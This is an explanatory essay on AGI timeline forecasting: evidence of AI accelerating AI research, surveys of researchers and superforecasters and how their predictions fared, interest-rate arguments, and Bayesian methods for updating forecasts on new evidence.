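Google DeepMind began this period ahead and finished it well behind. This may be partly because it released several small, cheap models in those months and because the table ends before Gemini 4. But weaker models would also give its researchers less help. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that Google DeepMind got a much smaller speed-up because its models were substantially worse at programming and AI research. The essay adds that the speed-up could be larger if most of the company's staff were using Anthropic's models.

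OpenAI's gain was close to Anthropic's, so whatever happened at Anthropic probably wasn't unique to it. The table can't show whether AI caused either gain.

### Naam's doubts

Ramez Naam, a sceptic about recursive self-improvement, argued in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026) that an intelligence explosion was not imminent. The article appeared in September, before METR published its assessment, and compared test results with real work at OpenAI and Google. If the tasks that AI can reliably do inside a company lengthen much more slowly than the tasks it can do in tests, then AI adds research effort more slowly than test scores suggest, and the feedback from AI to faster AI progress is weaker.

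METR's finding is evidence against the view that AI has hardly sped up AI research, but it is weaker evidence against those who accept that the pace has risen and doubt that it will keep rising. Even a company whose r is below the threshold would speed up when AI first took over much of its research. It would look much like a company heading for an explosion until the later doublings began to take longer.

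Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, has come to doubt that the debate about AI's dangers should depend on whether there will be one. How much the question matters for forecasts depends on which level of AI is being forecast. An AI that is already close to matching the best human researchers could get there at a steady pace, without an explosion. Reaching top-expert-dominating AI within months of that point, as the AI Futures Project expects, is much harder unless progress continues to speed up.

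## How well experts and forecasters have predicted AI

Anyone who puts a date on AGI has to guess at things nobody has measured well, such as how quickly good research ideas run out. The accuracy of earlier predictions is one guide to how much weight these guesses deserve. It is too early to check most forecasts of AGI itself, but the same people have also predicted test scores, revenue and particular feats, and many of those predictions can now be checked.

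### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the sample sizes below, its *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) gives the 2016 date, and its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the later dates.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by | Expected wait |
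|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 years |

The forecast date hardly moved in the first six years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a separate 2019 survey of 296 researchers, also found no significant change, although its respondents expected many narrower milestones sooner. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date moved 13 years earlier, which cut the expected wait by more than a third. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in the meantime. AI Impacts had also widened its invitations from two publication venues to six, so the populations surveyed weren't quite the same. Such a large shift in one year is a reason not to treat the new date as accurate to within ten years.

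About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts could reach took part in its 2023 survey. AI Impacts' *FAQ* makes a good case that this didn't distort the answers much. The invitation said only that the survey was about the future of AI progress, and on average 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. People who had studied in Asia took part less often and expected HLMI earlier, so a perfectly representative sample might have given a slightly earlier date. But Grace and colleagues acknowledge that the respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. Grace sees little reason to think their forecasts are highly reliable and treats them as rough estimates.

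The fourth survey took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts published it only in September 2026, under a title describing advanced AI as "sooner than we thought". But its respondents had not yet seen an AI reach gold-medal standard at the mathematics olympiad, let alone solve a Millennium Prize problem.

### Tasks, occupations and a gap of 69 years

In the 2023 survey, some respondents estimated when HLMI, which is defined in terms of tasks, would be possible. Others estimated when "full automation of labour" would be possible, meaning that people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116.

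These answers are hard to reconcile, because an occupation is made up of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every occupation, so full automation of labour shouldn't come later than HLMI. Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation also requires companies to put the machines to work. But under the survey's definition, it requires only that people could build them, so slow adoption doesn't explain the gap. A more likely reason is that the second group had just been thinking about particular jobs, such as surgeon and AI researcher, and could more easily imagine what a machine might get wrong.

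The form of the question mattered as well. AI Impacts asked half the respondents to name the year by which a milestone would have a given probability, and asked the other half for the probability by a given year. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gives the median answers:

| Milestone | When asked for a year | When asked for a probability |
|---|---|---|
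| HLMI | 50% within 20 years | 30% within 20 years, 50% within 40 |
| Full automation of labour | 50% within 70 years | 2% within 20 years, 10% within 50 |

Researchers from the same pool therefore put even odds of HLMI at either 2043 or 2063, depending on which number the form asked for.

Adamczewski combines all these answers into one curve, which gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. This median is 26 years later than the 2047 date most people quote from the same survey. Adamczewski advises against quoting any single year because the researchers disagree so much. A quarter of them put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%.

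### Mathematics and other tests

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters predicted, among other things, how well AI would do on four tests by the middle of 2025. Superforecasters are people who were among the most accurate in earlier contests about world events. The institute later worked out what probability each group had given to AI doing as well as it did:

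| Test | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

AI reached the olympiad's gold-medal standard in July 2025. The experts had given this 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters had, so by Bayes' rule the result favours the experts by that factor. Multiplying the factors for all four tests gives about 65 to 1, but this overstates the evidence because the results weren't independent. They all depended on how fast language models improved, which makes them closer to one large surprise than to four.

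AI researchers' forecasts were further off for harder mathematics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the median researcher surveyed in December 2024 didn't expect AI to solve an unsolved Millennium Prize-level problem until about 2054. OpenAI's agents did so within two years of the survey.

The institute's current project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), regularly questions 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Spread evenly over fifteen years, that is only about 6% a year, so a solution in 2026 should have surprised this panel too, although its forecast looks much better than 2054.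 Todd had given a similar feat a 7% chance by the end of 2027. The median expert also expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by 2030, and AI scored 94% by September 2026.

Such examples are a biased test of forecasters. If an event predicted for 2030 or 2054 has already happened, the forecast was too slow, but forecasts that were too fast can't be shown to be wrong until their dates pass. Questions whose deadlines have arrived, like those in the 2022 tournament, are a fairer test, and there too AI did better than most people expected. Most LEAP forecasters also thought AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%.

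Todd argues that people underestimate future test scores in particular because a rise from 2% to 4% looks tiny, but can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Suppose a model's odds of solving a problem double every four months. If it starts at 2%, it reaches 14% after one year and 57% after two. Somebody who saw the 12-point gain in the first year and expected another 12 would predict only 26% for the second, even though progress had been steady.

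### Time horizons, revenue and *AI 2027*

Ajeya Cotra's forecast of METR's time horizons became outdated within two months. In January 2026, the best model could do software tasks of about five hours with 50% success. Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. In March, Cotra raised the year-end guess to over 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In November, METR reported that the best models could finish tasks of about a working week, near the top of the January range and well below the March guess. METR had changed its tasks by then, so the comparison is rough, but Cotra may have overcorrected.

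The LEAP panel made a similar mistake in April and May 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected an 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR published a result of 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

Todd compared these and other forecasts with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Someone who expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to eighteen months would have done quite well. Outcomes fell within Todd's range for three of his own five formal forecasts, and progress was much faster than he predicted for the other two.

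Revenue has also grown faster than most forecasters expected. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. But Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies may be too high.

The *AI 2027* scenario did better than most forecasts. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, and a preliminary update in July raised this to about 75%. Todd's estimate in October was 70% to 90%. The scenario was too cautious about revenue. It predicted that the leading company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year by then.

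The scenario came out in April 2025 and reaches superintelligence around the end of 2027. At 70% to 90% of its pace, the same events would end between spring 2028 and spring 2029. Its authors' median forecasts were later than 2027, so progress slower than the scenario doesn't mean they were too optimistic overall. They also graded their own work, and the result depends on the method. In February, averaging over single predictions gave 75%, while averaging over categories gave 65%.

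### Predictions that came too early

AI researchers have also often predicted progress too early. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the champion until 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that researchers would largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. *Life* magazine quoted him in 1970 as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, although he later disputed the quotation.

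Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012). More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the date of the prediction. They also reported that experts' predictions looked just like other people's, and Breezyscroll, a news site, cited a 2012 finding of this kind when it covered the 2023 survey. But Grace later found that the comparison rested on a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed, so the study is not good evidence that expertise is useless for predicting AI. The old predictions still show that brilliant people in the field can be wrong by decades.

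Until AGI exists, the only forecasts of it that can be proved wrong are those that predicted it too early. A forecast that AGI would come by 1985 was proved wrong when that year passed, but a forecast that it will not come before 2100 can be proved wrong only once AGI exists. The failures of Simon and Minsky are evidence that AI was harder than they thought, but they cannot be compared with the number of sceptics who were wrong about AGI, because no sceptic could have been proved wrong yet.

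Company leaders have missed shorter deadlines. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by 4 September 2026 and counted only one as correct, that AI would win olympiad gold by 2025. The four misses included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by then. Five predictions chosen for their prominence can't give a reliable success rate, and some missed by more than others. AI was writing over 80% of Anthropic's approved code by May 2026, so Amodei was about a year early at most about his own company. AI was still well short of Musk's target when his deadline passed.

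Some careful forecasters have also overestimated AI progress. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalls reasonably compelling arguments that AI might reach a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, reached a little over two hours. METR's best estimates didn't pass eight hours until early 2026.

Forecasts of small economic effects have held up much better. Todd wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on much as normal for a while, and most forecasters agreed. They were right, since neither GDP nor employment showed a large effect from AI by October 2026. So forecasters could be about right on the economy even when they had expected much slower progress in mathematics than occurred.

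### Interest rates and forecasting sites

Investors lose money when they are wrong, so some economists look for forecasts in market prices. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2023), Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue that if people expected AI to transform the world soon, interest rates would be high. People have little reason to save if they expect AI to make them very rich or kill them within twenty years, and when people save less, borrowers have to offer higher rates. But 30-year interest rates in the United States were only about 1.5% after inflation. Chow and his colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or markets were badly wrong.

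The size of the effect depends on how sure investors are. In a simple version of the theory, money that a bond pays after such a transformation is worth almost nothing to its owner today. If p is the chance of a transformation before the bond matures in T years, then

extra interest per year ≈ −ln(1 − p) ÷ T

| Chance of a transformation within 30 years | Extra interest on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|
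| 5% | 0.2 percentage points |
| 20% | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 7.7 points |

Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't regard a transformation as nearly certain. They are very little evidence of whether investors give it a 5% chance, because ordinary news about inflation or government borrowing moves rates by more than 0.2 points.

By 2025 the American 30-year rate had risen to about 2.5% after inflation. If AI were the whole reason for that extra point, the rise would imply a chance of about 26%, but large government deficits and changes in central-bank policy are simpler explanations. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tested the link more directly in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) and found that long-term rates tended to fall after major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. By Chow and his colleagues' argument, rates should have risen if each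 release made a transformation look closer. Stock prices and spending on data centres show that investors expect AI to make a great deal of money, but AI can do that without being AGI.

Forecasting sites give much earlier dates than those inferred from interest rates. Metaculus, where volunteers forecast thousands of questions, has questions about a weak form of AGI and a stronger form, which must also assemble a complicated model car. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts on questions like these moved from about 50 years away to around 2030, about five years away as of 2025, even where the definition includes robotics. Croxton reported in November 2026 that Sentinel, a group of forecasters who watch for global catastrophes, had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. These forecasters read the same news and often one another's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence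 than it would be if they had reached their dates independently.

### From test scores to AGI

AGI forecasts probably should not be corrected by the same factor as test forecasts. LEAP's experts expected AI to take about five years to reach 75% on FrontierMath, and it took about one. Shortening their remaining wait for AGI by the same factor would move their median from 2050 to about 2031. But part of the error on FrontierMath probably came from misjudging how test scores rise, which has no obvious counterpart in a forecast of AGI. The same correction would also have made their economic forecasts worse.

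Forecasters' errors about AI test results cast more doubt on their AGI dates when both predictions relied on the same belief. If somebody put AGI in 2060 because they thought machines would be slow to master difficult reasoning, the results of 2026 remove their main reason. Someone who chose 2060 because robots need data that nobody has collected could have been wrong about every mathematics test and still be right about the date. Errors about tests therefore matter more for forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher, whose work includes much programming and mathematics, than for forecasts of HLMI or transformative AGI.

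Forecasters can also learn from their mistakes. Superforecasters did worst on the tests of 2025, but by spring 2026 their median year for AGI was 2047, slightly earlier than the experts' 2050. They also expected AI to do eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030. Moving the superforecasters' new dates earlier to allow for their old mistakes might repeat a correction they had already made.

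No one has a track record of predicting AGI itself, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of settled forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Questions about the speed of AI research bear more directly on AGI than a mathematics score does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that asked whether, within the next few years, AI would make as much progress in two years as it had made from 2018 to 2024. The median probability was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18% when they assumed that AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects. The experts' 20% is two and a half times the superforecasters' 8%, a gap about as wide as on the 2025 tests, where the experts were more accurate.

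## Which evidence should move the estimate, and by how much

People who start from different probabilities, like the superforecasters at 8% and the AI experts at 20% in that pilot study, can still agree on how strong a piece of evidence is. To judge its strength, they have to ask how much more probable the evidence would be if AI were close to some milestone than if it weren't.

### Updating with odds

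Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A credence of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9. The rule then becomes

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose someone gives AGI within five years a 10% chance, then reads that AI has doubled the pace of research at one company. They think such a report had a 30% chance of appearing if AGI is that close and a 4% chance if it isn't. (All these figures are illustrative.) The likelihood ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.04, or 7.5. The odds rise from 1 to 9 to 7.5 to 9, or a probability of about 45%.

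Companies and evaluators can make mistakes. If the risk of a mistaken report adds nine percentage points to both probabilities, they become 39% and 13%, the likelihood ratio falls to 3, and the new credence is only 25%. The ratio falls this far because even a modest risk of error more than triples the smaller probability. With a ratio of 3, someone who started at 8% would move to 21%, and someone who started at 20% would move to 43%.

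The same evidence should also count only once. Someone who has already taken METR's assessment of Anthropic into account should hardly change their estimate again when they hear that another forecaster read the assessment and changed their mind.

### Good news and its absence

A credence should equal the average of the credences a person might hold after the next piece of news, weighted by how probable each outcome is:

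credence now = (chance of the news × credence if it comes) + (chance of no news × credence if it doesn't)

Anyone who would raise their estimate on seeing a piece of evidence must lower it at least a little if the evidence doesn't appear. Eliezer Yudkowsky called this conservation of expected evidence in a 2007 essay. In the first version of the example, the reader should have expected the report with probability 0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.04, or 6.6%. The report would raise their estimate from 10% to 45%. If it doesn't appear, their estimate should fall to 7.5%, since 0.066 × 45% + 0.934 × 7.5% comes to 10%. The drop is small because the report was improbable.

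The AI Futures Project used this reasoning in April 2026 to weigh the views of AI company researchers who expect automated AI research soon. If nobody at the companies expected automated coding by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do must count slightly in its favour.

It also follows that a result everyone expected should not change anyone's estimate. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls that GPT-5 was exactly on trend in 2025, although the public thought it was a flop. That October the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought they needed another decade. Two months later, after trying newer ones, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Epoch AI's index of ability had kept rising at much the same pace. Karpathy did learn that agents had become reliable enough to use,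 which the index doesn't measure. But someone who had expected both the trend and its practical effects had no reason to change their forecast in either month.

If people can tell in advance which way the next news will move their estimate, they should move it now. Todd found that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress over 18 months, which suggests that forecasters weren't moving far enough after each surprise. Tadepalli worries about the opposite mistake and calls people's reactions to METR's assessment "suspiciously asymmetric". That criticism is fair of anyone who moved sharply towards early dates in November but wouldn't have moved towards later ones if METR had found no acceleration.

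### Greenblatt's two revisions

Ryan Greenblatt has published three estimates of the probability that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028. His estimate was about 25% at the start of 2025. He lowered it to about 15% in August 2025 and raised it to just under 30% in the spring of 2026.

Greenblatt lowered his estimate in a year when progress was faster than usual. He calculated that METR's time horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 210 days over the longer term. But he had thought a much faster year was quite possible, with large jumps from bigger training runs and more reinforcement learning, and those jumps hadn't come. To meet the deadline, AI would probably need to succeed at month-long tasks 80% of the time by the start of 2028. That would require a doubling every 96 days, which he gave about a 25% chance. Even then, he thought getting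 from there to automated research engineering would probably take more than a year. His estimate for the start of 2033 fell only from 50% to 45%, since a steady, fast trend counts against an early date more than a later one.

In 2026 several models in a row beat his expectations. Writing for Redwood Research, he described agents finishing programming projects that would take a person months or years, as long as the results were easy to check. He had expected AI to manage checkable tasks about 4 times as long as those in METR's collection, but the factor seemed to be about 20. But he also saw that AI's judgement in cases that weren't straightforward was improving much more slowly than its other skills, and his agents did many stupid things when he had them do safety research.

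The disappointments of the first part of 2025 lowered his estimate from 25% to 15%, a likelihood ratio of about one half, and several months of surprisingly good models then raised it again, by a ratio of a little over 2. His estimate also depends on the definition. He gave 30% for reaching the point where a company would rather lose all its human researchers than go back to the AI of 2020, but perhaps 26% for full automation, where losing those researchers would slow the work by only about 5%. He called these numbers unstable, and said another week of thought had moved him somewhat towards later dates.

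### Four updates from the AI Futures Project

The authors of *AI 2027* have also moved in both directions:

| When | Change | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder several years later than in their previous model | They expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding |
| April 2026 | Automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) and from early 2032 to mid-2030 (Lifland) | Time horizons were growing faster |
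| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | New methods and data |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027; in August Kokotajlo, the most optimistic about speed, had given it 50% before 2029 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

The April change was based partly on measurement and partly on judgement. After METR published a new version of its tests and results for three new models, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. Nobody had measured that requirement, and he changed it because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The lower requirement removes about 1.6 doublings, which at 4 months each accounts for roughly six of the approximately eighteen months by which the date moved forward.

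In August the AI Futures Project wrote that its modelling and evidence had improved and that it felt "somewhat more confident". Within three months, a result occurred that had a chance below 4% under even the most aggressive version of its model.

### What a surprise does to the model

The model had made the speed-up that Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's assessment look very improbable. Perhaps AI is moving faster than the model allows, or perhaps the measurement is wrong. Bayes' rule divides the credence among the possible explanations according to how well each one predicted the result. These figures are invented:

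| Explanation | Credence before | Chance of such a report | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is right, with its August settings | 70% | 4% | 24% |
| AI helps research much more than the model allows | 10% | 50% | 42% |
| Estimates of this kind are unreliable | 20% | 20% | 34% |

The surprise therefore supports the fast view, but it also discredits the model and increases the suspicion that the measurement is wrong. Someone who trusted METR's methods completely would drop the last row and give 64% to the explanation that AI helps much more than the model allows.

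In December 2025 the group moved its dates later, mainly because it expected AI to help researchers less before full automation. METR then found that the help was large, and correcting that assumption moves the dates earlier. But the group's model misjudged the autumn of 2026 from three months away, so it also deserves less trust about 2027 and 2028, when it has to predict stages that nobody has observed. A reasonable forecaster would move their median earlier and spread their probability more widely, including over late dates. Lifland and colleagues published five days after METR, and said they valued speed over removing every possible error.

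One surprise can also support two claims to different degrees. METR's assessment changed Davidson's view of how soon AI will automate AI research more than his view of whether runaway progress will follow. Anthropic's models gained about two years' worth of ordinary progress, and he was surprised that a gain of that size could supply so much extra research work. The assessment gave him much less reason to revise his view of whether extra work keeps producing discoveries when computing power for experiments is limited. It is evidence against the extreme view that extra work barely helps, but not against the milder view that computing power will eventually limit progress to several times its present pace.

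### How far each kind of evidence separates the views

Evidence is useful to the extent that people who disagree expect different results. On the fast view, AI is close to doing AI research by itself, while on the slow view, something important is still years away. The table gives illustrative chances of five results during 2027 under each view, and shows how each result would change the credence of someone who starts with 10% in the fast view and 90% in the slow one.

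| Result in 2027 | Chance on the fast view | Chance on the slow view | 10% becomes, if it happens | 10% becomes, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New records on tests with checkable answers | 98% | 90% | 11% | 2% |
| A randomised trial in which AI doubles what ordinary teams finish | 60% | 30% | 18% | 6% |
| A second company shows that AI has doubled its pace of progress | 60% | 15% | 31% | 5% |
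| AI matches experts on open-ended research, in the opinion of judges who don't know which work is whose | 70% | 10% | 44% | 4% |
| A superhuman AI researcher arrives | 50% | 5% | 53% | 6% |

Benchmark records should move the estimate least, because both sides expect them. As Greenblatt explains, an agent that can check its own work can write a set of tests and then keep correcting its mistakes for as long as somebody pays for the computing power. Sceptics already accept that AI is very good at this. A year without new records would move the estimate much more, from 10% down to about 2%.

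Randomised field trials are better evidence because they measure ordinary work and assign access to the AI at random, although people who expect AI to help them may not join. A disappointing result might also be due to slow organisations, and an excellent one might come from an AI that assists people well but can't choose a research direction.

A speed-up at a second company would bear more directly on the fast view, but the companies' reports so far differ. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed, though much of its evidence was redacted, while Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration. OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 workdays for every human workday by mid-August, up from less than one before June, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. But very little of the agents' output was high-level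 planning, and a person had to step in at least once in more than half of their successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI expected overall progress to rise less than these measures of activity.

A convincing replication would also have to report how much computing power the researchers had for their experiments. Tadepalli points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause at Anthropic, but didn't rule out faster growth in compute for experiments. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling the growth of experiment compute would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. A company whose researchers have become more productive has good reason to give them more chips, so higher productivity and more experiment compute probably occur together. Naam wants Anthropic to publish the kind of detailed records that OpenAI has released, which would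 let outsiders try to separate the two.

Results on open-ended work would better distinguish the views, because forecasters' predictions about it differ widely. In the spring of 2026 Greenblatt thought that AI with the research taste of top human experts was at least several years away at the current rate of improvement. In November Lifland and colleagues extended a recent trend in research taste and arrived at July or September 2027. A good blind comparison between AI and expert research plans should therefore move the estimate more than many test records. Such comparisons are hard to run, since the judges may need to carry out the plans to learn which were good. Wiblin describes some easier substitutes, in which AI systems manage simulated vending machines, a real café and a real shop. He considers the gap between tidy and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions about when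 AGI will come.

The arrival of the machine itself separates the views most. The 53% in that row is the credence that the fast view was right about why the machine arrived. Nobody would doubt by then that the machine exists, but the reason it arrived would still matter for predicting what comes next.

### An uneventful 2027

Suppose that one forecaster gives a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving during 2027, and that another gives it 5%. If the year ends without one, each of them has to remove the probability they had placed on 2027 and scale up the rest. The figures for later years are invented:

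| | Forecaster at 50% | Forecaster at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival in 2027 | 50% | 5% |
| Arrival in 2028 | 20% | 5% |
| Arrival in 2029 | 10% | 5% |
| Later or never | 20% | 85% |
| **After an uneventful 2027:** arrival in 2028 | 40% | 5% |
| **After an uneventful 2027:** arrival by the end of 2029 | 60%, down from 80% | 11%, down from 15% |

In one year, the first forecaster's date for even odds moves eighteen months, from the end of 2027 to the middle of 2029, while the other forecaster's estimate hardly changes. The first forecaster's new date follows from the forecast they made beforehand, though critics would probably accuse them of changing the date to avoid being proved wrong.

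An onlooker who trusted the two forecasters equally would also learn little from one uneventful year. The sceptic gave such a year a 95% chance and the bolder forecaster gave it 50%, so it favours the sceptic by a factor of only 1.9. The onlooker's trust in the bolder forecaster would fall from 50% to 34%. If the machine did arrive, the factor would be 10 in the other direction, and that trust would rise to 91%. But if the two kept giving the same chances for each coming year, four uneventful years in a row would favour the sceptic by about 13 to 1.

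This assumes, as Lifland and colleagues' forecast does, that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so an uneventful 2027 caused by a treaty or a new law wouldn't count against the forecast. If the year was uneventful but time horizons kept growing tenfold a year and research taste kept improving, the bolder forecaster could reasonably think they had been wrong by a year or two. If both stalled, the forecaster should lower their estimate by much more than the table shows.

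### Tests stated in advance

A result is easier to interpret honestly when people have said beforehand what would count. Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 is one of the next to fall due. Writing for Redwood Research, Greenblatt gave the company some credit for making a forecast at all, but wished the forecast had been more precise and had included predictions for intermediate stages. He gave it only a 6% chance, so its failure should barely change his other estimates, while people who believed it would have to revise theirs a good deal. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It relied on its own measurements when it announced that it had reached its previous goal, the automated research intern. Such a target is a better test if someone outside the company does the measuring.

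At the end of 2024 Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who had recently left a policy post at OpenAI, chose ten tasks for a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027:

1. Follow a new film, including its jokes and twists, and explain the characters' motives.
2. Do the same for a new novel.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
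5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description.
7. Write a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
8. Write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar, on the same condition.
9. Make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, on the same condition.
10. Turn proofs written in ordinary mathematical language into a form that a computer can check.

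Brundage wins his bet with Marcus if AI can do eight of the tasks. He staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, which is a good bet only if he thinks the chance of success is above 91%, though the money goes to charity either way. The AGI Society notes that Marcus referred to these criteria in September 2026, when he answered Jensen Huang's claim that AGI had arrived. Marcus had published them almost two years earlier, so nobody could accuse him of inventing a new test after seeing what Astra could do.

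AI is already close on some of the tasks. Astra helped turn the Navier–Stokes proof into a form a computer could check, and it learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, although commercial video games are far larger. The threshold is still demanding, because a system that managed the other seven tasks would need one more, either the book, the screenplay or the discovery. Whether a novel deserves a Pulitzer is also a matter of taste, so the outcome could depend on the judges.

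Ege Erdil, a prominent sceptic, expects full automation to take until about 2040, which makes his predictions for 2027 useful. According to Patel, he thinks that by then AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the online games shop, and to control robots that do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Because Erdil already expects these achievements, they would be no reason to abandon his view for Kokotajlo's, even if they made headlines. Failure to reach them would suggest that progress is slower than even he believes.

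The laundry prediction matters more for HLMI and transformative AGI, which include physical work. Someone who thinks general-purpose robots are decades away should raise their estimate if they see a machine fold a stranger's washing as fast as a person does. They should raise it less if the machine has practised for months on the same shirts at the same table.
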